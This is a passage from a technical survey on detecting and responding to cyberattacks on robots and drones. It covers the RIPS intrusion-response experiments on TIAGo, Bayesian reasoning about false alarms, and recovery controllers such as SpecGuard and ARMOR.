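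Neither RIPS paper reports an experiment that started with a Snort alert, so this path from alert to mode has not yet been tested on their robot.

### The experiments on TIAGo

In the trial by Martín and colleagues, TIAGo drove between two work areas, and its shortest path crossed a high-security zone. The researchers emulated the core of RIPS, so the trial tested the response to an intrusion, not its detection. After 12 seconds, the level changed to alert. The camera stopped sending images, the zone closed, and the robot took a longer path around it. At 40 seconds, the level rose to compromised, which also cut off the laser scans and movement commands. The level returned to alert at 47 seconds, although RIPS's rules would have required a person for that step. It returned to default at 70 seconds. The camera then restarted, and the robot drove back through the zone.

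Soriano-Salvador and colleagues later tested a working prototype of RIPS while TIAGo acted as a receptionist, a task from the robot competition RoboCup@Home. The robot has to lead guests to a living room, introduce them and offer them a seat. The task used more than 56 nodes and 213 topics. RIPS ran on a separate laptop, and the researchers repeated each attack ten times per setting.

In the first experiment, an unauthorised program subscribed to the front camera's images. The images normally had four subscribers, so a fifth triggered the rule, and RIPS switched off the camera.

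In the second experiment, a legitimate node that recorded video turned malicious and sent the robot towards a restricted area. RIPS raised the level to compromised, which closed the area to navigation.

For the third, the same node published a message containing code that an attacker could use to open a command line on another computer. RIPS detected the code by its byte pattern and halted the robot.

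The table gives the median time from the start of the attack to the response. For the camera, this time is calculated from the number of images the intruder received, at 30 images a second.

| Attack | Monitor's interval | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the camera | 0.5 s | 0.83 s |
| Unauthorised access to the camera | 0.1 s | 0.17 s |
| Unauthorised navigation | 0.1 s | 0.82 s |
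| Malicious code, one topic monitored | 0.5 s | 0.32 s |
| Malicious code, one topic monitored | 0.1 s | 0.16 s |
| Malicious code, nearly all topics monitored | 0.5 s | 1.19 s |
| Malicious code, nearly all topics monitored | 0.1 s | 1.09 s |

The measured delays for the camera are close to one and a half monitoring intervals, or 0.75 and 0.15 seconds, which fits the way the monitor works. An intruder arrives, on average, half an interval before the monitor next reads the list of subscribers. The engine replies quickly, but the monitor collects the reply only at the end of the following interval. An owner can therefore shorten the delay by choosing a shorter interval, but the monitor must then check more often.

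The delay in the navigation attack was longer than the interval explains, and the paper doesn't break it down. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, TIAGo travels 1.2 metres in 0.82 seconds. In the video of the experiment, the robot stopped short of the restricted area, but it might not have stopped in time if it had started a metre away. Part of the difficulty is that this prototype can't read ROS 2 actions, including the one that sends the robot to a place. It could only detect that the video recorder had subscribed to navigation progress reports. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor can reject a goal before the robot moves. Combined with RIPS, it might prevent this attack altogether, as long as it could tell which node had sent the goal.

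With nearly all topics monitored, the median delay in the third experiment corresponds to at most 1.8 metres of travel at top speed. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues say that the robot would cover less than 3 metres in the worst case, but this matches one of their average delays, and individual runs must have been slower. (Another average, 3.8 seconds, comes with a standard deviation too large for ten such runs, so the medians are safer to use.)

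The experiments show that a restricted mode can take effect on a real, fairly complicated robot within about a second. They are weaker evidence about detection, because the researchers wrote each rule for the attack it had to catch and reported no false alarm rate. An engineer who opens the camera images to fix a fault, for example, would also count as a fifth subscriber and could set off a false alarm.

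None of the three attacks was purely physical, although the threat model for RIPS includes attackers who rearrange the robot's surroundings, blind its camera or deceive its object recognition. The researchers expect rules about message contents to detect the resulting values. Such a rule might catch an impossible laser reading, but the boxes produce readings that are possible.

### The point cloud and the cost of monitoring

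Soriano-Salvador and colleagues first planned to have RIPS subscribe to every topic, but this slowed down the network and the other nodes. Another program received fewer than 2 messages a second on the topic it was reading when RIPS subscribed to some selections of topics, and more than 9 with others. The point cloud, a continuous stream of three-dimensional measurements from TIAGo's depth camera, was enough on its own to slow the whole application, so the researchers excluded it from monitoring.

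A monitor's consistency check needs the point cloud to distinguish a printed fire extinguisher from a real one. If RIPS doesn't receive these depth measurements, its rules can't compare them with the camera's label.

But the check needs only a small part of the stream. Suppose a depth camera measures 300,000 points 30 times a second and uses 16 bytes per point. That is 144 megabytes a second, more than a gigabit network connection can carry. The part of a single measurement that covers the extinguisher might contain 3,000 points, or 48 kilobytes, and the patrol robot needs it only once per inspection. A small program on the computer connected to the camera could cut out these points, run the shape check described earlier and publish the result on a separate topic. RIPS could then monitor that topic without handling the full stream. However, it would depend on the program being intact, and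 an intruder on that computer could make the program report a cylinder every time.

The Greenwich detectors required very little computing because they used single numbers instead of images or point clouds. Vuong's decision trees took about 0.7 milliseconds to process each second of data. Without the Bayesian network, Bezemskij's detector needed 1.7 microseconds per reading on a first-generation Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so it could check 100 data sources in about 0.17 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules in RIPS also took little time. In a benchmark, the engine spent most of its time encoding and decoding messages between its two programs, which the researchers plan to merge.

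### What an attack on one device does to the robot

RIPS has one alert level for the whole robot, but the harm depends on which part an attacker has reached. *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (Giaretta and Loutfi, 2024) proposes a framework for considering what an attack on a device would do to the robot's task and to its "embodiment integrity", meaning whether its body stays undamaged. The paper's examples are hypothetical.

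| Attacked device | Effect on the task | Effect on the body |
|---|---|---|
| Arm of a wheeled robot that collects objects | The robot can't pick anything up | None |
| Wheel motors of the same robot | It may leave its course | It may collide with something, though its camera reduces the risk |
| Gyroscope of a two-legged patrol robot | It can't continue the patrol | It may fall |
| One of the patrol robot's two laser scanners | None if one scanner is enough | It may crash if it needs both |

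The framework is based on two propositions. First, a robot's software should have information about how much disruption the robot can tolerate, including from partial failures. For example, an attacker could slow the gyroscope's messages just enough to make the robot lose its balance. Second, the software should have information about which disruptions it can reduce, and how. If an attacker makes one wheel spin too fast, the robot could speed up the opposite wheel to stay on course. If that fails, it could stop the other three wheels and turn on the spot.

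Giaretta and Loutfi connect the propositions to two established computer security guides, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and MITRE ATT&CK. They argue that a robot needs an explicit record of which devices serve which tasks. Such a record would be a practical improvement to RIPS. Switching off TIAGo's front camera does no harm because the robot doesn't need it to navigate, but the same mode could leave a robot that steers by its camera unable to navigate. Cutting all movement commands stops a wheeled robot but could make a two-legged one fall over.

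The framework is still only a concept, without an implementation or a method for measuring how much disruption is tolerable. Some proposed countermeasures also need more thought. For example, a robot that turns on the spot may avoid driving into a wall but still hit a person next to it with its arm. The framework also does not cover the attacks using the boxes or the printed extinguisher very well, because it begins with a device that an attacker has disrupted, and in both attacks every device on the robot works.

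### How independent the monitor is

All of these systems depend on a monitor that the attacker doesn't control. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker can take over other nodes but not RIPS. Running RIPS on its own laptop makes this more plausible than running it on the planner's computer, but RIPS still gets its data from the robot's other nodes and needs them to carry out its decisions.

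ROS 2 often sends each subscriber a separate copy of a message, so a hijacked node could send a malicious message to the planner without sending it to RIPS. RIPS therefore requires multicast, in which a publisher sends one copy to all subscribers. It also requires authentication, encryption and strict mode, because its rules identify nodes by name.

These protections don't guarantee that the data is true. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) showed that authenticated robot data can misreport what the robot did. Even a monitor on a perfectly secure computer could approve a false account of the errand if all its information came from the robot.

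To avoid this, the monitor needs at least one measurement of its own. For the delivery robot, the owner could add a cheap GPS tracker with its own battery and mobile connection that reports to a server outside the robot. If the robot reports being on the main street and the tracker reports being in the alley, the server can raise an alarm without determining which is wrong. Thieves could also fake the GPS signal, but they would then have to keep the tracker's false position consistent with the robot's false reports.

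Bezemskij's detector was independent in a different way. It ran on a Raspberry Pi attached to the vehicle's internal network and received messages directly from the network's devices. But it had to read those messages, and he notes that encrypted data would make its results unreliable. A designer who encrypts the internal network has to give the monitor the keys and protect them on the monitor too.

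Moving the detector off the vehicle also makes it depend on the network connection. Vuong developed a neural network that uses the order of the measurements over time, and reports considerably higher accuracy than with the simpler methods. It needed more computing power than the vehicle could easily provide, so Vuong sent the data to a remote server. A flood of traffic can disrupt that connection. The server could raise an alarm after, say, ten seconds without data, but a robot that drives through areas with poor reception would then cause false alarms.

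A monitor also needs a way to act that doesn't pass through the compromised computer. System Modes is software, so an intruder with root access, which Laflamme gained on the Unitree G1, might block a mode change or keep sending commands to the motors. For the most serious alarms, the monitor's computer could use a relay to cut power to the wheels. This suits a delivery robot on a pavement if its brakes hold without power.

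## Judging whether an alarm means an attack, and responding safely

Before letting a monitor cut power to a robot's wheels, a designer has to consider how likely an alarm is to mean an attack and whether stopping the robot would make things worse. An alarm shows that a reading, route or task is abnormal, but it rarely shows why.

### One alarm, several causes

Thieves can use boxes to delay the delivery robot enough to trigger the progress monitor, but so can a lorry that sheds its load or a worn wheel that slips. Sensor alarms are just as ambiguous. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) notes that most methods for detecting sensor attacks can't distinguish an attack from a faulty measurement, such as a wrong position from a GPS receiver in a tunnel.

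The owner needs to know what caused an alarm because a worn wheel needs repair, while an attacker may try again with a better plan. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, developed a mathematical test to tell faults from attacks. It uses an observer, a program that estimates disturbances that a model of the system can't explain, and it separated the two in their simulations. Such tests can be wrong. In a simulation in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020), a faulty actuator alone raised the attack signal of an earlier method.

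Attackers can also imitate faults. As *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) points out, an attacker generally wants to escape notice, which is of no concern to a fault. The size and shape of one disturbance are therefore weak evidence, and the circumstances often reveal more:

- **Repetition.** A lorry blocks one street. Boxes that appear on every new route within a minute are hard to explain as an accident.
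- **Timing.** A worn wheel slips on empty runs too. If the delays occur only when the robot carries medicine, somebody may be choosing the moment.
- **A security alert.** A port scan or an odd login shortly before the delay makes an attack more likely.
- **Other robots.** If five robots report the same blocked street, the cause is probably roadworks. If five robots in different towns develop the same steering error on one day, a worn part is an unlikely explanation, but a faulty update and an attack on the whole fleet both remain possible.

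But agreement among robots doesn't rule out an attack. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes false satellite signals that shift the reported positions of a whole drone swarm together. The distances between the drones still match the reported positions, so comparing the drones with one another doesn't reveal the attack.

### How much one alarm proves

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm means an attack:

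P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

Suppose attacks occur in 1 of 10,000 missions, and a detector catches 95% of them and raises false alarms in 1% of attack-free missions. In a million missions, the detector catches 95 of 100 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms. Therefore, 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, come from attacks.

The owner could add a second detector with the same error rates and act only when both raise an alarm. How much this helps depends on whether the two detectors make their mistakes independently.

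| Condition for acting | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms per million missions | Chance that it is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector raises an alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both do, with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Both do, and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

Requiring both alarms lowers detection from 95% to about 90%, because each detector misses some attacks that the other catches. This loss may be acceptable if the detectors' errors are independent. In the last row, detection falls by the same amount, but the owner gains almost nothing in return.

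Errors are dependent when the detectors share a sensor or anything else that can fail. The delivery robot's residual check and its progress monitor both use the position estimate. If tall buildings disturb GPS reception, the residuals grow and the robot also appears to be behind schedule, so one harmless cause triggers both alarms. Owners can measure this dependence without recordings of attacks by counting how often the second detector also went off during the first detector's false alarms on ordinary missions. A share near 1% suggests independence, while a share near 50% means that the second alarm adds little evidence to the first.

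Other evidence can enter the calculation as well. It is easiest to work with odds, which compare the number of attacks with the number of harmless cases:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | no attack)

After one alarm, the odds of an attack are 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105. If, for example, a port scan precedes 30% of thefts and 0.1% of ordinary missions, and is otherwise unrelated to the first alarm, a scan alert multiplies the odds by 300 and raises the probability of an attack to about 74%. The absence of a scan alert multiplies the odds by 0.7, which lowers the probability only from 0.9% to 0.7%, so it is weak evidence that the robot-level alarm was false.

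All these results depend on the assumed rate of attacks, which few owners know. In a district where thieves attack 1 in 100 missions, a single alarm from the same detector has a 49% chance of indicating an attack. An owner should therefore revise the rate after a theft, and probably use different rates for different places.

### What false alarms do to operators

At the original rate, an operator would deal with about 105 false alarms for every real one. Requiring an abnormal reading to persist before the alarm goes off can reduce the number of false alarms. *Federated Flight Anomaly Detection with Self-Supervised Forecasting* measured the effect of this on detectors of abnormal flight data. The detectors used either a separate alarm threshold for each client (a participant that trained the shared model on its own data) or the same threshold for all clients.

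| Threshold | Required persistence | False alarms per hour | Anomalies detected | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | None | 202.1 | 87.8% | 0.44 s |
| Same for all | None | 66.0 | 87.2% | 0.72 s |
| Separate | 0.3 s | 27.0 | 86.1% | 1.75 s |
| Same for all | 1.0 s | 7.5 | 81.7% | 3.92 s |

The third setting removes 87% of the first setting's false alarms and loses very few detections, which seems a good trade-off for a slow robot. But a drone moving at 10 metres per second travels 39 metres in 3.92 seconds, and 7.5 false alarms an hour is still one every eight minutes.

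False alarms may lead people to stop responding. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "cry wolf" effect. Designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, so most alarms turn out to be false. Operators then lose trust and respond later or less often.

Experiments don't always find this effect. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had people search sonar images for underwater mines with the help of software that raised more or fewer false alarms. They told only one group about the change in the rate, and the change had a significant effect in the uninformed group. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds in road scenes whether the sounds were more or less reliable. The paper also cites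 simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates. In another simulator study it cites, false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored the system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

These studies concern sonar operators and drivers. The results may not carry over to people who supervise a fleet of robots, because they also have to divide their attention among many machines. It still seems sensible to show the operator how often a given alarm has been right and the evidence behind it, such as "third blocked street in two minutes", which is easier to judge than a red light.

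### Choosing a response

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a cheap response. Suppose a theft would cost the owner €5,000 and a response would certainly prevent it. After a single alarm, when the probability of an attack is about 0.9%, that response is worth up to about €47. This justifies a phone call that takes €2 of somebody's time, but not sending a van for €60. At a probability of about 47%, the limit rises to about €2,370, so sending the van is well worthwhile. Where an attack could injure someone, the potential harm is much greater, so even a weak alarm can justify an expensive precaution, provided the precaution isn't itself dangerous.

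A robot has roughly six kinds of response, each with its own risk.

| Response | When it is suitable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | The robot can wait safely | The person is slow or used to false alarms |
| Slow down | The robot's position or an obstacle is uncertain | An attacker gains time |
| Distrust one sensor | Several independent sources contradict it | The robot discards a sound sensor |
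| Replan | A route is blocked or suspicious | The new route is the one the attacker wants |
| Restrict functions | There are signs of an intruder | The robot loses something it needs |
| Stop | A collision is imminent and the robot can stand still safely | The robot falls, blocks traffic or waits for its thieves |

Stopping is often safe for a wheeled robot on a pavement, but Colledanchise calls it naive as a general strategy and gives two counterexamples, an autonomous car on a highway and a drone over a crowd. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes hard in its lane, a driver following 40 metres behind at the same speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react will travel 45 metres before braking, so the cars will collide even if both brake equally hard. A drone that switches off its motors 30 metres above a crowd hits it about 2.5 seconds later at about 24 metres per second,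 ignoring air resistance. The car should move to the hard shoulder, and the drone should fly clear of the people before it lands, as long as each still has enough reliable sensors to do so.

Sabouri rates recovery from a failure as trivial for wheeled robots, which can stop where they are; complex for four-legged robots; and impossible for drones, which are likely to be destroyed. A four-legged robot has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and a delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step on a staircase. The robot should therefore reach level ground and lie down before anything cuts its power.

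Giaretta and Loutfi suggest having the robot compensate for an attacked device and also isolating that device so that the intruder can't use it to reach others. They warn that a robot has to account for the combined effect of several disrupted devices. For instance, it might cope with losing its camera or its laser scanner, but not both.

If the robot can't recover by itself, Colledanchise proposes a rescue team of people or other robots that repairs it on the spot or takes it away for maintenance. The robot, a passer-by or another robot nearby could call the team. He points out that this makes false alarms and hoax calls possible, which could be dangerous. Thieves could, for example, send the only team across town with a hoax call before they attack. An operator could reduce this risk by checking a caller's report against the robot's own authenticated data, though a robot under attack may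 not be able to send any.

Colledanchise adds that these strategies assume reversible actions, meaning that the robot or the rescue team can undo their effects in a finite number of steps. Reversibility is a useful criterion when the alarm is uncertain. Waiting in a busy street is reversible, since the robot can resume its errand after a false alarm, but landing in a river is not. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the place. If the delivery robot stops in the main street and calls its owner, it loses a few minutes, but stopping in the alley makes it easier for the thieves to catch.

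### Experiments on recovery

Researchers have tested some of these responses on drones and rovers with false sensor readings. Many designs use a simplex architecture, in which one controller flies the normal mission and a recovery controller takes over after an alarm. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes this architecture and gives an example in which false satellite signals raise a drone's altitude reading, so it descends. The recovery controller replaces the reading with a prediction from a physical model and returns the drone to a safe height. If the drone can identify which sensor is false, it can also use the others, which makes recovery more accurate.

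Identifying which sensor is false is a separate detection problem. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes DeLorean, a system that did this with a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 5% when attackers falsified several sensors. It then estimated the missing values from data recorded before the attack and from the sensors it had not identified as false.

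Early recovery methods mainly prevented an immediate crash, which *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) showed isn't enough. In one test, an earlier method kept a drone in the air after a gyroscope attack, but at 15 metres, below the required minimum of 25, so it could have hit an obstacle. SpecGuard is a recovery controller that learns by trial and error in simulation. Its reward depends on how well the vehicle keeps to 12 rules, such as staying inside a permitted area and at least 5 metres from obstacles.

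In simulation, SpecGuard completed 92.1% of missions during abrupt attacks and 90.4% during gradual ones. The five earlier methods completed 37.5% to 46% during the abrupt attacks, and most of their failures ended in collisions. SpecGuard had no collisions, even in the missions it failed to complete. Attacks on most sensors delayed the missions by 3.2% to 6.88%. On real vehicles, it completed 18 of 20 missions with a drone and all 20 with a rover, again without a collision. With only 40 real missions, the true collision rate could be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers inserted the false readings through software and attacked one sensor at a time.

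Some of the same researchers have since built a controller that needs no alarm (*ARMOR*; Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025). They trained it in two stages. In the first, a neural network in a simulator receives the sensor readings, along with which sensor is under attack, by how much and for how long. It turns these into a compact description of the drone's state, from which the controller learns to fly. In the second stage, another network learns to produce the same description from the last 200 time steps of sensor data alone. Only this second network and the controller fly the drone, whether or not there is an attack.

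The comparison is with RARL, an older method that trains a controller against a simulated adversary.

| Attack in the test | ARMOR: missions completed | ARMOR: crashes | RARL: missions completed | RARL: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five types, one sensor each | 88% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Gradual GPS errors | 80.7% | 0% | 63.2% | 18.4% |
| Gyroscope, after training on GPS attacks only | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
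| Gyroscope and accelerometer, after training on GPS attacks only | 50% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| GPS, after training on gyroscope attacks only | 70% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| GPS and accelerometer, after training on gyroscope attacks only | 55% | 8% | 5% | 80% |

The last four rows matter most for security, because a real attacker may well use a method that the designers did not train for. ARMOR does far better than RARL in those rows, but it still fails in 30% to 50% of missions. All of these tests used one simulated drone. ARMOR's 88% and SpecGuard's 92.1% aren't directly comparable, because the attacks and simulators were different.

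Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, take a more cautious approach. They trust no sensor in advance but assume a maximum number that an attacker can falsify. The filter works in four steps:

1. It goes through every combination of sensors that could be the sound ones.
2. For each combination, it checks whether some state of the drone would explain all the recent readings and commands, within the usual noise. If so, that state is plausible.
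3. It looks for the command closest to the planned one that keeps the drone safe in *every* plausible state.
4. If no such command exists, it sets the drone's speed to zero.

A simplified example has a drone flying towards the edge of its permitted area at 5 metres per second. One position sensor puts the edge 2 metres away, the other puts it 6 metres away, and either could be false. The safety rule has the form

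h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

where h is the distance to the edge. With γ set to 0.1, the drone may use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance in each step of 0.05 seconds. If it is 6 metres from the edge, it may fly at 12 metres per second, and if it is 2 metres away, at 4. The filter has to satisfy both conditions, so it lowers the speed from 5 to 4. It never determines which sensor is lying, and the mission continues, only more slowly.

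Tan and colleagues prove that the system stays safe as long as a suitable command always exists, and demonstrate the filter in simulation and on a real drone. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in general and that some attacks leave a system at risk whatever it does.

Recovery methods for groups of robots are newer. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* gives some drones an absolute position reference that the false satellite signals don't affect. The others correct their positions by measuring their distance from these drones. In a simulation where the false position shift grew by 1 centimetre per second for 400 seconds, the position error reached 3.6 metres without recovery. With recovery, it stayed at about 0.45 metres for drones with a reference and 0.56 metres for those without.

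All of these systems recover from false readings of position or motion, but SpecGuard, for example, does not cover attacks that target laser scanners or project images at cameras. A better position estimate would not help the delivery robot against the boxes.

### Alarms provoked to stop the robot

A monitor that can halt a robot gives attackers a new way to halt it. Chip designers already have this problem with sensors that detect tampering. *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)* warns that an attacker may set off such sensors to cause a denial of service.

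Some drones may be vulnerable to the same trick. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) reports that the widely used ArduPilot software makes a drone land when its residuals exceed a threshold for more than one second. An attacker who wants the drone on the ground therefore has no reason to be stealthy, because crude interference lasting just over a second might be enough. SpecGuard's developers warn that a drone that lands automatically may end up in the attacker's hands. Requiring the residuals to stay above the threshold for longer would not help much, since the attacker can keep transmitting.

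Restricted modes have a similar weakness. In the RIPS experiments, the system switched the camera off when a fifth subscriber to its images appeared, so a burglar who can start such a subscriber could disable a patrol robot's camera. Because RIPS normally needs a person to lower the alert level, the camera might stay off for hours. An attacker could also cause false alarms for a week in the hope that the operator will ignore the alarm raised during the theft.

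The most promising defence is a response that lets the robot keep working. SpecGuard's developers tested such a response, although for a different purpose, by deliberately triggering false alarms in 500 simulated missions without an attack. The recovery controller broke none of its rules. A version with a simpler reward that counted each rule only as kept or broken had a violation rate of about 25%, so a badly trained recovery mode can itself be a hazard. ARMOR has no alarm for an attacker to provoke. Tan and colleagues' filter slows the drone only as much as the plausible states require, but an attacker who makes these states contradict each other badly enough can still force it to stop.

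A drone that has to land can still choose where. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose a language model that receives the camera images and ranks possible sites. In their example, it must rank two empty buildings above two crowded ones. A separate program would check that the chosen site is safe and within reach. To make the model harder to manipulate, they would split its input into several partial versions and take a majority vote over the answers. The design must also specify when to ask a person for help and when to return to the normal controller. They have outlined this system but not yet evaluated it. Their criteria would also need to cover theft, because an empty roof that is safe for bystanders may be convenient for a thief.

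For the delivery robot, the owner could let a single alarm trigger only minor, reversible responses, such as a call and a wait in a busy street, and require independent evidence before a long shutdown. Restrictions could expire after, say, ten minutes unless new evidence appears, although a patient attacker could wait for them to expire or provoke another alarm. The owner should also record where alarms occur. Ten unexplained halts at the same corner in one week are a good reason to send somebody to look, even if each seemed harmless.
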